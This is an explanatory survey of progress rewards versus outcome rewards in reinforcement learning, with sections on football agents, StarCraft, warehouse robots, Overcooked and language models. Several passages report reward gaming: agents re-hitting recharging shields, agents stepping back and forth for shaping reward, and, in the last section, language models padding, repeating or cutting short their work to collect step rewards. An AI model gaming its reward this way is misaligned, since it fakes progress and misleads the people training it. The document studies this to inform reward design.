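A progress reward helps most early in training, when the agent rarely achieves the outcome, but it can distort the agent's choices for as long as it lasts. This suggests starting with progress rewards and removing them later, as Skinner's trainer stopped feeding the pigeon for steps it had already mastered. There is good evidence for starting with them but weaker evidence for removing them, because few studies compare removing a progress reward with keeping it. The best-known systems reduced the weight of progress rewards during training but did not remove them.

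### Reducing the reward on a timetable

The simplest schedule multiplies the progress reward by a weight λ that falls steadily during training:

reward at training step k = outcome reward + λₖ × progress reward, where λₖ = max(0, 1 − k/K)

The progress reward reaches zero at step K. In the earlier example, CHECKPOINT rewarded dribbling more than passing as long as the reward for each region was above about 0.07. If a designer lowers that reward evenly from 0.1 to zero over 100 million steps, passing becomes the better choice after about 29 million, which leaves the agent 71 million steps to learn it. K is hard to choose in advance. If it is too small, the agent loses the progress reward before it can score, and if it is too large, the agent spends most of its training on the wrong aim.

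Two robotics papers from 2026 support reducing the weight of progress rewards late in training. *AtomicRL* compares rewards for finishing each part of a long manipulation task with denser rewards for progress within each part. With one of its two learning algorithms, the less frequent rewards worked better. Its explanation is that dense rewards guide a robot that seldom succeeds, but later dilute the reward for finishing the task and encourage small local gains. It therefore reduces the weight of its shaping reward linearly.

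*From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) tests different schedules for the weight of a progress reward on a simulated pushing task. The reward comes from a graph of states that the system builds as the agent explores. Keeping the weight high until the end gave worse results than lowering it late in training. Using the full weight from the start also slowed learning, probably because the early graph was unreliable. A learned progress reward may therefore need a weight that rises before it falls, whereas CHECKPOINT is equally accurate throughout training.

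Switching from progress rewards to outcome rewards during training helps less when the progress reward does no lasting harm. Oppliger and colleagues found that agents trained to align crystals eventually performed equally well with either reward, so removing the dense reward would have brought no benefit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tests a dense-to-sparse schedule for language models, as discussed in "Does the same trade-off appear in training language models?"

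### Letting match results set the weights

A designer can let match results determine how much each reward counts, instead of setting a schedule in advance. DeepMind's paper *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* did this with 32 agents trained to play two-a-side football in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each player had a spherical body that could accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicked the ball by spinning to hit it with one of its two fixed arms. A match lasted up to 45 seconds and ended with the first goal. Each match used four players chosen at random from the 32 agents, so every agent had many different teammates.

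The agents had four rewards:

- a reward when their team scored
- a penalty when it conceded
- a reward for the player's speed towards the ball
- a reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal

The last two are progress rewards, and neither encourages cooperation. The reward for running to the ball draws both teammates to the same place. It also doesn't penalize running away from the ball, and the same flaw led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to ride in circles.

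Each reward j had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ. An agent maximised the expected value of

Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ² rⱼ,₂ + …)

where rⱼ,ₜ is the amount of reward j at time t. With separate discount factors, an agent can plan far ahead for goals while considering only the next moment when it runs to the ball. The players acted 20 times a second, so a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of one second and 0.995 gives ten seconds.

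Population-based training adjusted these numbers in a repeated cycle:

1. The agents played matches, and each learned from its own weighted rewards.
2. The results updated each agent's Elo rating, a measure from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another.
3. The training program occasionally compared an agent with another chosen at random. If the first agent's expected win rate was below 47 per cent, which means that it was about 21 rating points behind, it received a copy of the other's neural network.
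4. For each setting, including the reward weights, the weaker agent had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the stronger agent's value. The program then made small random changes to some of the settings.

With the progress rewards, agents soon began to beat an opponent that moved at random. The weight on the reward for running to the ball then fell quickly relative to the other rewards. The agents also came to value this reward only over the short term, while their horizons for goals and for moving the ball towards goal grew longer.

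In DeepMind's study, the penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. Match results led to both changes. Song and colleagues reduced the same penalty by hand to rescue a failed training run.

The progress rewards still mattered at the end of training. Early in a match, they made up most of the agents' expected return. Once one team had a clear advantage, the expected rewards for scoring and conceding became larger.

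### From dribbling to passing

The players' behaviour changed along with the weights. They first learned to rush at the ball and crowd around it, then gradually ran at it less and spread out more. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, and eventually as common as interceptions over the same distance. The total number of passes stayed flat, so longer passes were replacing shorter ones.

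The researchers also set up a situation in which passing was clearly useful. One player had the ball with both opponents in front of it, and its teammate waited on the left or the right. The table compares the same agent at two points in training. Each pair of numbers gives the counts for the two teammate positions during the first five seconds of 100 episodes.

| Training steps | Successful passes | Interceptions |
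|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

After 5 billion training steps, the player always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate stood. By 80 billion, it looked for a pass and chose its direction according to the teammate's position. In one recorded episode, the teammate passed the ball straight back, as human players do to get round a defender.

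None of the rewards were for passing, so this is good evidence that a team can learn to cooperate from progress rewards that don't encourage cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the falling weights were responsible. The study added progress rewards only to agents whose weights were already evolving, so it didn't compare evolving weights with fixed ones. The opponents also improved during training, which could explain the cooperation, since dribbling alone works less well against better defenders.

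### Capture the flag

The method came from an earlier DeepMind project, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). The project trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A team scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while its own flag is safe there. Players can tag an opponent to send it back to its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

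The game awards points for events such as picking up a flag. Each agent had its own reward weights for thirteen of these events, and population-based training adjusted the weights to increase the agent's chance of winning. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag, the first step towards a capture. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. The schedule therefore changed the relative sizes of these rewards instead of removing them all.

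Following a teammate became very common midway through the 450,000 training games, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common towards the end, as the penalty for opposing captures grew.

Agents trained only on winning learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players. Agents with evolving rewards clearly surpassed those players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of these agents and still won only 25 per cent of games. However, the agents with evolving rewards also had a more elaborate neural network and trained in a varied population, so the reward weights may account for only part of their advantage.

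Jaderberg and colleagues note that population-based training is greedy, meaning that it favours whichever agents are winning now. It may discard weights that would have produced a better team after more training. It also takes much more compute than a fixed timetable because many agents must learn at once.

### Starting with an easier task

A curriculum changes the task instead of the reward. Suppose training in the earlier ten-move task begins one move from the goal. The agent needs three tries on average to find the last move. The designer then moves the start back by one move, and the agent needs about three more tries to find the new move, because it already knows the rest. It learns all ten moves in about 30 episodes with no progress reward, whereas an agent that always starts at the beginning needs about 59,000 episodes to reach the goal once.

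An agent trained this way has no habits from a progress reward to unlearn, but it can still learn bad habits from an easy task. For example, it may learn to shoot from anywhere because that works against a weak goalkeeper, even though it would fail against a good one.

In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) trained players for DeepMind's two-a-side game with a three-stage curriculum. First, one player learned to score on an empty pitch. Then a new player learned to beat the first. Finally, a team of two learned to beat a pair of players from the second stage, who could not coordinate because they had never learned to account for a teammate. New players also learned from their opponents' recorded experience, which raised the success rate in the one-against-one stage by 20 per cent.

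Samtani and colleagues compared a reward for goals alone with a dense reward that also covered approaching the ball and moving it towards goal. The dense reward gave much higher success rates. But the players in each stage started with untrained networks, so the result shows again that progress rewards help beginners. The comparison doesn't test whether players who can already score would do better if they were rewarded only for goals.

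Samtani and colleagues kept the dense reward in place throughout training. In DeepMind's study, the weight on chasing the ball fell, and so did the players' speed towards it. Samtani and colleagues' players also slowed down after an early rush, but their speed towards the ball then rose for the rest of training. They did not show the same trend towards spreading out, although long passes still became more common. The lasting reward for approaching the ball may have kept the players chasing it, but the two studies also used different algorithms and opponents.

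The curriculum needed just under 40 million interactions with the game, while DeepMind's study used at least a thousand times as many, 40 to 80 billion. However, Samtani and colleagues acknowledge that their players' coordination was less explicit, so the two studies didn't achieve the same result.

### How quickly should the task get harder?

*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (Schraner, 2022) reports on several curricula in Google Research Football. The table gives the best average return for each type of curriculum over 100 eleven-a-side episodes against the hard built-in opponent. On the opponent difficulty scale, 0.95 is the hard setting.

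| Curriculum | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | −1.4 |
| Full matches against easy, medium and hard opponents | −2.08 |
| Short drills and full matches | −0.85 |
| Difficulty rises by 0.05 after every 100 training iterations | −0.48 |
| Difficulty rises by 0.001 whenever the average return exceeds 0.9 | 1 |

A curriculum with three large steps in difficulty did worse than no curriculum, and only the one with about 950 tiny steps produced a positive return. That curriculum also made the task harder only once the agent was doing well, so the results don't show whether the small steps or the waiting mattered more. Schraner thinks the drills helped less because their starting positions differ so much from those in full matches.

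*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also raised the difficulty only after the team succeeded, and it trained all ten outfield players. Training began with the players and the ball close to the opponents' goal and with slow opponents that tired easily. When the team played well enough, it moved up to the next of ten levels, where it faced a copy of itself from the previous level. Goals came often at the easy levels, so the same outcome reward gave the team much more feedback.

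At full difficulty, the team played 80 per cent of its matches against the newest saved versions of itself and the rest against older ones. It then faced the whole pool of earlier teams, meeting each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the team's chance of beating that opponent. An opponent it beat half the time therefore appeared 25 times as often as one it beat 90 per cent of the time.

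The table compares TiZero with the hard built-in opponent and with TiKick, which learned from recorded matches and was the strongest earlier program for the full game. Passes and assists are averages per match.

| Team | Matches won | Passes | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 19.2 | 1.30 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 7.0 | 0.61 |
| Built-in, hard | 15.6% | 11.5 | 0.20 |

The curriculum quickly brought TiZero to a level just below the hard built-in opponent, and the later self-play produced the rest of its improvement. Lin and colleagues did not train a football team without the curriculum, so it is uncertain how much it contributed to the final result.

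TiZero also received small progress rewards, and Lin and colleagues do not describe removing them. The team earned 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, so its high passing figures are partly what it was trained to produce. It also lost 0.001 when players stood too close together. If this penalty applied on every step, the total for staying bunched up for a whole match would equal the penalty for conceding three goals. TiZero is therefore evidence for making the task harder gradually, but not for ending training with rewards for goals alone.

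### Many styles first, then goals alone

Song and colleagues did remove their progress rewards. Their benchmark paper describes a two-phase procedure for training stronger football teams.

In the first phase, the researchers trained several series of teams, each with a different choice of the style rewards described earlier. Each new team in a series started from the previous team's network and learned to beat a mixture of earlier teams. They chose the mixture so that no team already in the pool could beat it on average. This phase quickly produced a range of playing styles, even if none of the teams was especially strong.

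In the second phase, a main team trained against the whole pool with the SCORING reward alone, and most often played the opponents it struggled against. Exploiters trained against the newest version of the main team, then joined the pool so that the main team had to fix the weaknesses the exploiters had found.

This is a sensible way to use progress rewards, because a team that plays oddly because of its rewards can still be a useful opponent for another team. But Song and colleagues did not compare this method with one that kept the extra rewards in the second phase, so we don't know how much removing them helped.

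The researchers also intervened by hand, so they warn that others may not be able to reproduce the full procedure. They released their code and some of the trained teams instead. Choosing a team because it passes well works like a progress reward that people give between training runs, so goals were not the only influence on how the teams played, even in the second phase.

### What can go wrong when the reward changes

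An agent may keep a habit after the reward for it has gone, because it no longer tries anything else. Suppose the player in the earlier example has learned to dribble under CHECKPOINT, and the designer then removes that reward. Passing now leads to a goal 30 per cent of the time and dribbling 10 per cent. If the player already knows how often dribbling leads to a goal, it needs about 21 passes for the difference to be twice its standard error. That takes about 210 attempts if the player still passes one time in ten, but about 21,000 if it passes only once in a thousand. The designer can help by removing the reward while the agent still explores, or by making the agent explore more afterwards.

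The closest evidence from football comes from Song and colleagues' eleven-a-side study. Later teams inherited a charging style with the first team's network and kept it despite extra rewards for defending. But the style came from a flaw in the opponent rather than from a progress reward that the researchers later removed.

The opposite problem is that an agent can forget a skill that no longer earns a reward before it learns why the skill was useful, as when Su and colleagues' robots stopped controlling incoming passes. Practising against older opponents, as TiZero did, helps preserve the skills needed to beat them. A designer can also keep some of the easier tasks in training.

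A sudden change also makes the agent's value estimates wrong. In the same example, the player has learned that its position is worth 0.5 with CHECKPOINT, because it expects to dribble. Without the reward, neither choice is worth that much, so both look like mistakes compared with the old estimate. Their ranking stays the same, but learning is noisier until the estimate adjusts. If the designer lowers the weight by one hundredth at a time, each reduction changes the value of dribbling by only 0.004.

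Changing the weights also causes a problem for algorithms that learn from stored experience, because the stored rewards reflect the old weights. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, an agent that had just received a new network and settings paused its learning until it had collected fresh experience. Some of the agents also kept a separate value estimate for each reward. In principle, such an agent can adapt to a new weight by rescaling one estimate instead of relearning the total. These agents reached a given score against the test teams after 15 billion steps, while similar agents with a single estimate took 35 billion. However, the agents with separate estimates finished slightly weaker against those teams, and their separate discount factors may also explain the faster start.

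Potential-based shaping avoids much of this trouble. It doesn't change which policy is best, so the designer doesn't need to remove it. If the designer removes it anyway, adding Φ(s) to the estimated value of each state s gives exactly the estimate without shaping.

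## Do other cooperative games give the same answer?

Other cooperative games mostly give the same answer, but the algorithm matters a great deal. In three small StarCraft battles, a widely used algorithm won at least three-quarters of its games with progress rewards and none when rewarded only for the result. But with a suitable algorithm, simulated warehouse robots learned to make deliveries when rewarded only for deliveries. Results also differed among the games covered earlier. A Dota 2 team learned from wins and losses alone, while capture-the-flag agents learned nothing that way.

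### Rewards for damage in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of short battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each soldier on the learning side is a separate agent that sees only what is near it, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The learning side wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out.

All the agents share one team reward. By default, they earn points for damaging enemies, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the simulator scales the total so that the maximum is about 20. Researchers can instead choose an outcome reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the default so that results are comparable, which is one reason few studies compare the two rewards.

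In the default reward, winning counts for less as the number of enemies grows. Suppose each enemy has 45 points of health. Against three enemies, the bonus for winning is 55 per cent of the maximum reward. Against thirty, it is 11 per cent, and a team that kills 29 of them and then loses still receives 86 per cent of the maximum.

Agents can also earn some of the damage reward twice. Zealots, a common type of enemy, have shields that recharge when nobody is attacking them, so a team can hit a Zealot, wait and hit it again. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) reports an average return of 21.15 for one algorithm in a battle against Zealots, which is above the usual maximum. Recharging shields would explain this. The paper also notes that higher returns in SMAC do not always mean higher win rates.

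### Winning without the damage reward

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with both rewards. They used QMIX, weighted QMIX and their own exploration method, CMAE. They also tested both versions of QMIX with a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. Each cell in the table gives the win rate, averaged over five runs, first with the win-or-loss reward and then with the default reward.

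| Method | 3 Marines v 3 Marines | 2 Marines v 1 Zealot | 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0% → 98% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 75% |
| QMIX with bonus | 12% → 97% | 20% → 96% | 0% → 78% |
| Weighted QMIX | 3% → 98% | 0% → 99% | 0% → 92% |
| Weighted QMIX with bonus | 12% → 99% | 19% → 96% | 0% → 95% |
| CMAE | 48% → 99% | 44% → 98% | 0% → 81% |

This is strong evidence for progress rewards, because the researchers judged every team by its win rate and most of the gaps in win rate are very large. In the third battle, the Stalkers can win only by retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps, killing the Zealots one at a time. A team that has learned half of this tactic still loses and earns −1, the same as a team that stands still. With the default reward, the team that has learned half the tactic earns more for every extra hit.

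A win-or-loss reward can also encourage a weak team to run away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a defeat after 50 steps is worth −0.61 at the start of the battle, and one after 100 steps is worth −0.37. A team that can't yet win therefore does better by delaying defeat, much as the five-a-side footballers did better by keeping the ball than by attacking.

The result differs from the one in football, where DQN gained little from CHECKPOINT. Like DQN, QMIX learns the values of actions, but it never won without progress rewards. The football DQN controlled only one player at a time, so it had no learning teammates to coordinate with.

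Without the damage reward, CMAE did better than the other methods because its agents explore together. In another test task, two agents on a 15-by-15 grid must push a heavy box to a wall, and the box moves only if both push the same way at the same time. The agents and the box can be arranged in about 11 million ways, but the reward depends only on the box's position, and there are 225 of those. CMAE counts how often the team has seen each value of a small part of the state, such as the box's position. It then picks a rarely seen value as a shared goal and rewards the agents for reaching it. CMAE solved this task and two similar ones in every run, while ordinary Q-learning never did, even with a bonus for new states.

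Other "sparse" results for SMAC may not be comparable with these. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) points out that some studies call a reward sparse even if agents also receive it when a single soldier dies. Its own agents receive a reward only when all the enemies are dead.

### EMTC: learning from remembered successes

Even with the damage reward, most of the algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested lost the hardest SMAC battles. In the corridor battle, six Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings and must use the narrow part of the map to avoid being surrounded. Moving into position earns no reward, so the damage reward does little to help the team find this plan.

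Zhao and colleagues also tested EMTC, which gives a team a bonus based on its remembered successes, on six SMAC battles with the default reward. EMTC recognises a situation by compressing the state into four numbers and looking for a stored state with similar numbers. A poor compression can give similar numbers to a surrounded team and a winning one, so EMTC trains the compression to give similar numbers to slightly altered copies of the same state and different numbers to other states.

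In EMTC's consistency check, if H(s) is the best remembered return from state s, the mismatch after a move to s′ with reward r is

Δ = |r + γH(s′) − H(s)|

and EMTC multiplies the bonus by

β = exp(−Δ² / 2w²)

The tolerance w falls from 1.2 to 0.6 during training. With a mismatch of 2 points, the team receives 25 per cent of the bonus at first but 0.4 per cent by the end. In tests with a fixed tolerance, a high tolerance led to fast early learning but poor final results, and a low tolerance made early learning very slow.

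The table gives final win rates in three of the battles.

| Method | 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | Corridor | 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 70.4% | 37.6% | 12.8% |
| QPLEX | 50.6% | 75.0% | 7.8% |
| QPLEX with EMU | 90.3% | 73.4% | 60.5% |
| QPLEX with EMTC | 100.0% | 97.4% | 75.0% |
| CDS | 85.0% | 81.5% | 29.4% |
| CDS with EMU | 92.1% | 84.0% | 65.2% |
| CDS with EMTC | 100.0% | 99.2% | 89.4% |

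EMTC's largest gains over its predecessor, EMU, were about 24 percentage points. In three of the hardest battles, removing either the new compression or the consistency check lowered the win rate.

On the corridor map, one successful plan used a single Zealot as bait while the other five surrounded the enemy. Another plan, which split the team into two groups of three, failed. The remembered values were consistent along the first path and inconsistent along the second, so EMTC kept the bonus for the first plan and cut it for the second. No reward specified either plan. But every team in these tests also received the damage reward, so the StarCraft results show that remembered successes can add to a progress reward but don't show whether they can replace one.

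### Warehouse robots and foragers

Papoudakis and colleagues released two games with rarer rewards. In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots carry requested shelves to a workstation and then put them back. Each robot sees only the 3×3 area around it, and the team earns a reward only for a delivery. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food scattered over a grid. Each agent and item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level.

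The table gives the best average return of each algorithm in the warehouse, over five runs.

| Algorithm | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 21.2 | 49.4 | 27.0 |
| IPPO | 20.2 | 31.8 | 19.8 |
| MAA2C | 8.4 | 32.5 | 10.3 |
| IA2C | 8.2 | 26.3 | 6.5 |
| COMA | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| VDN | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| IQL | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| MADDPG | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
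| QMIX | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The top four algorithms all adjust the policy directly, using estimates of how good each state is. IPPO and IA2C train each robot separately, while their counterparts MAPPO and MAA2C use information from the whole team during training. The other five also estimate the value of actions, which Papoudakis and colleagues think is harder when rewards are rare. They conclude that methods such as VDN and QMIX, which divide the team's value among its members, need fairly frequent rewards to learn that division.

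The comparison was uneven, though, because the top four algorithms and COMA had 40 million steps of training and the rest had 4 million. The rest were given fewer steps because they can reuse old experience. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave every algorithm 40 million steps on harder versions of the warehouse. QMIX still learned nothing, so a lack of training probably wasn't its main problem. But with four robots in the tiny warehouse, CDS averaged 27.4 and QPLEX 11.7, compared with 17.1 for MAPPO. Like QMIX, CDS and QPLEX divide the team's value among its members, so at least some methods of this kind can learn from rare rewards. The evidence is better for CDS, because QPLEX's results varied widely between runs.

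In the foraging tests, some algorithms scored much lower on larger tasks even though the reward rule stayed the same. On an 8-by-8 grid with two agents, QMIX scored 0.96 out of 1 and IA2C scored 1. On a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and more food, QMIX scored 0.09 and IA2C scored 0.89. Agents that wander at random are much less likely to meet at the same item on a large grid. In the 2025 tests, which again gave the algorithms equal training, QPLEX scored 0.98 with two agents on a 12-by-12 grid and 0 with five agents on a 20-by-20 grid, while MAA2C scored 0.81 and 0.78 on the same two tasks.

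Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that two exploration methods, EMC and MASER, did badly in most of the tasks tested, including some with rare rewards, which should have suited them. Both base their bonuses on estimated values, which can be misleading when the team has hardly ever succeeded.

### Cooking together in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put up to three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The basic reward is only for deliveries. Because this reward is sparse, researchers often add small rewards for steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot or picking up the finished soup, then fade them out during training. A reward for picking up an ingredient needs more care, because a cook could keep picking it up and putting it down. A reward for putting it in the pot is harder to exploit, since the pot soon fills up.

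Papadopoulos and colleagues trained cooks in three kitchens without discussing any such additions. The table gives average returns for some of their algorithms.

| Algorithm | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 286.8 | 487.8 | 0.1 |
| MAPPO | 280.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CDS | 186.7 | 70.0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 86.7 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 0 | 300.0 | 0 |

MAPPO did well in one kitchen and failed in another, and QMIX did the reverse. QMIX averaged 300, plus or minus 300, so some runs probably learned the task while others earned almost nothing. None of the 11 algorithms learned the task in Coordination Ring, where the cooks share a ring-shaped route, although most trained for 100 million steps.

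Researchers developed Overcooked to study cooperation between people and AI, but these cooks played only with the partners they had trained with. A pair can score well by settling on a habit, such as always walking clockwise, but either cook can then block a new partner who walks the other way. Rewards for ingredients would not prevent this, because they teach only the steps of making soup. To learn to adapt to other people, a cook must train with partners who have different habits.

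### ARMS: learning the shaping reward

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, tried to learn a progress reward automatically. In their pathfinding game, 8, 16 or 32 agents move around a 20-by-20 grid with many obstacles, and each agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. A route planner marks a path for each agent, and the agent receives a reward of 0.01 each time it steps onto a marked square. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal gave out the accumulated total every 20 steps. This is still a progress reward, and agents get nothing extra for reaching a goal.

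ARMS repeats two steps. The agents practise with the learned reward, which completely replaces the original. The program then compares pairs of 16-step stretches of play and adjusts the learned reward so that the stretch with more of the original reward also has the higher learned total. If the learned totals are A and B, the model gives the first stretch a probability of being better of

eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

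and training raises this probability when the first stretch did earn more. These comparisons are noisy, because a delayed payment may be for squares the agent reached before the stretch began.

Abboud and Gal prove that the learned reward preserves every Nash equilibrium if it ranks all of each agent's possible episodes in the same order as the original reward. The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. Suppose a safe plan earns 1, and a risky one earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky plan is better, with an average of 1.5. If the learned reward replaces 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 1 and 1.1, it keeps their order but lowers the risky plan's average to 0.55, so the safe plan now looks better. The agents in the experiments choose their actions partly at random, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria even when chance is involved.

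The table gives the total original reward that agents trained with IPPO were collecting by the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Agents | No shaping | Potential based on distance | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The potential was a fairly weak baseline because it ignored obstacles when measuring distance along the grid, and so penalised necessary detours. ARMS had no advantage when the agents received the original reward without delay.

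Despite these high totals, the ARMS teams had hardly learned the task. A team of 16 agents reached about one goal every two episodes, each 256 steps long. The agents had learned to step back and forth, which earned them a reward about half the time. This was like the bicycle that rode in circles, on a smaller scale. Abboud and Gal then trained new teams with much more exploration. Teams of 16 reached about 8 goals per episode, and teams of 32 reached about 30, or roughly one per agent. On 50 unfamiliar maps, the 32-agent teams had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping and 6.6 with the potential.

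The drop in collisions suggests better coordination, but Abboud and Gal give no goal counts for the teams trained without ARMS, so it is unclear how much ARMS improves performance on the actual task. The experiment also shows that if agents can exploit the original reward, a new reward learned by ranking their behaviour with it will have the same fault.

### What predicts the better choice?

The most useful sign is whether an untrained team ever succeeds by chance, which a designer can check before choosing a reward. If an untrained team fails in all of 3,000 episodes, its chance of success is probably below 0.1 per cent per episode, and an outcome reward alone will give it very little to learn from. If the team succeeds occasionally, the outcome reward is worth trying first, although the warehouse results suggest that occasional successes are not enough for some algorithms.

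Long sequences of joint actions make such successes much rarer. Suppose two agents next to a heavy box each choose one of four directions at random. Both push the right way once in 16 tries, and five times in a row about once in a million. A single agent that could move the box alone would make five correct pushes in a row once in 1,024 tries. This difference may explain why warehouse robots can learn from rewards for deliveries alone. A delivery takes many steps, but one robot can complete it without help, and the others mainly need to stay out of its way. With only two robots, training them separately worked almost as well as training them with shared information.

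If the outcome is too rare, the choice of reward depends on whether the designer can measure progress without assuming a particular strategy. Damage dealt is a good measure in StarCraft because a team can't win without it, whatever its tactics. The marked squares in the pathfinding game are a worse measure because an agent earns nothing when it leaves its path to let another pass. CHECKPOINT falls between the two because a football team usually has to move the ball forward to score but sometimes does better to pass it back.

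In some tasks, successes are rare and no measure of progress is neutral between solutions. In Coordination Ring, a reward for walking clockwise might prevent collisions, but it would impose that direction and could make the cooks worse partners for anyone who prefers to walk counterclockwise. Starting the cooks in a roomier kitchen would make deliveries more common without favoring either direction.

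## Does the same trade-off appear in training language models?

Yes, but the trade-off is milder when a model can already do some of the task before reinforcement learning begins. Many language models can, because they have learned from huge amounts of text and often from worked examples. A reward for correct final answers can then teach a good deal on its own. Rewards for individual steps can speed up training, but models have repeatedly learned to earn them by padding, repeating or cutting short their work. The evidence on teams of language models is limited.

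### Answers, steps and partial credit

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The model receives the outcome reward for a correct final answer or a finished task. It receives progress rewards, which researchers in this field call process rewards, for intermediate achievements such as a sound step in a proof, a useful tool call or a partial result.

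A program can often check a final answer, but scoring the steps usually requires a process reward model, which is a second neural network. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased or open to exploitation. Switching from outcome to process rewards therefore often changes how the rewards are computed as well as how often they are given, so a bad result may come from flaws in the reward model rather than from the more frequent feedback.

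*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that outcome rewards also credit faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, such as a calculation with two errors that cancel out.

Some papers also call a reward "dense" when it gives partial credit for the finished result, even though the model receives it only once, at the end. The two main comparisons from 2026 use this kind of reward. Results on Laidlaw and colleagues' artificial tasks suggest that partial credit can help a lot even when it comes late.

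### What pretraining changes

In the earlier ten-move task, an agent that already picks the right move 80 per cent of the time would reach the goal in about 11 per cent of attempts, far more often than one that chooses at random. Pretraining can similarly raise a language model's chance of success before reinforcement learning begins.

The head start matters a great deal for GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing it with the group:

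advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds and only success earns a reward, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* shows how much it can help to train a model on successful examples before reinforcement learning. On its travel-planning task, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, so fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts would contain a success. After the model had imitated 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, it succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, 83 per cent of groups would contain a success if all requests were equally hard, but the true share would be lower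 because successes cluster on the easier ones.

Pretraining doesn't help much if the training tasks are still too hard. A 3-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 25.9 per cent when trained only on hard requests, 45.3 per cent when trained only on easy ones, and 49.9 per cent when trained on a mixture.

### From checking steps to checking answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics problems. Both led to similar numbers of correct answers, but feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, led to correct reasoning more often. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a reward model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. They tested how well the models chose among finished solutions,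 so the result doesn't show that step rewards are better for training.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, mainly with outcome rewards. The company said that the steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. It also warned that a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking and that retraining it takes extra resources.

*Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur and colleagues, instead proposes scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually succeeding. If the chance is 40 per cent before a step and 55 per cent after it, the step earns 0.15. The method estimates the chance that a second model would succeed if it took over and finished the solution. According to *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), this gave 8 per cent higher accuracy than outcome-based methods and used compute or training data five to six times as efficiently.

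*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that methods that estimate those chances need many attempts from each intermediate state. Sixteen attempts from each of 20 steps would mean 320 attempts for one solution. A language model can restart from any point in a text, but a robot usually can't return to an exact earlier position. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only final outcomes to train a model to check steps, so it doesn't need step labels.

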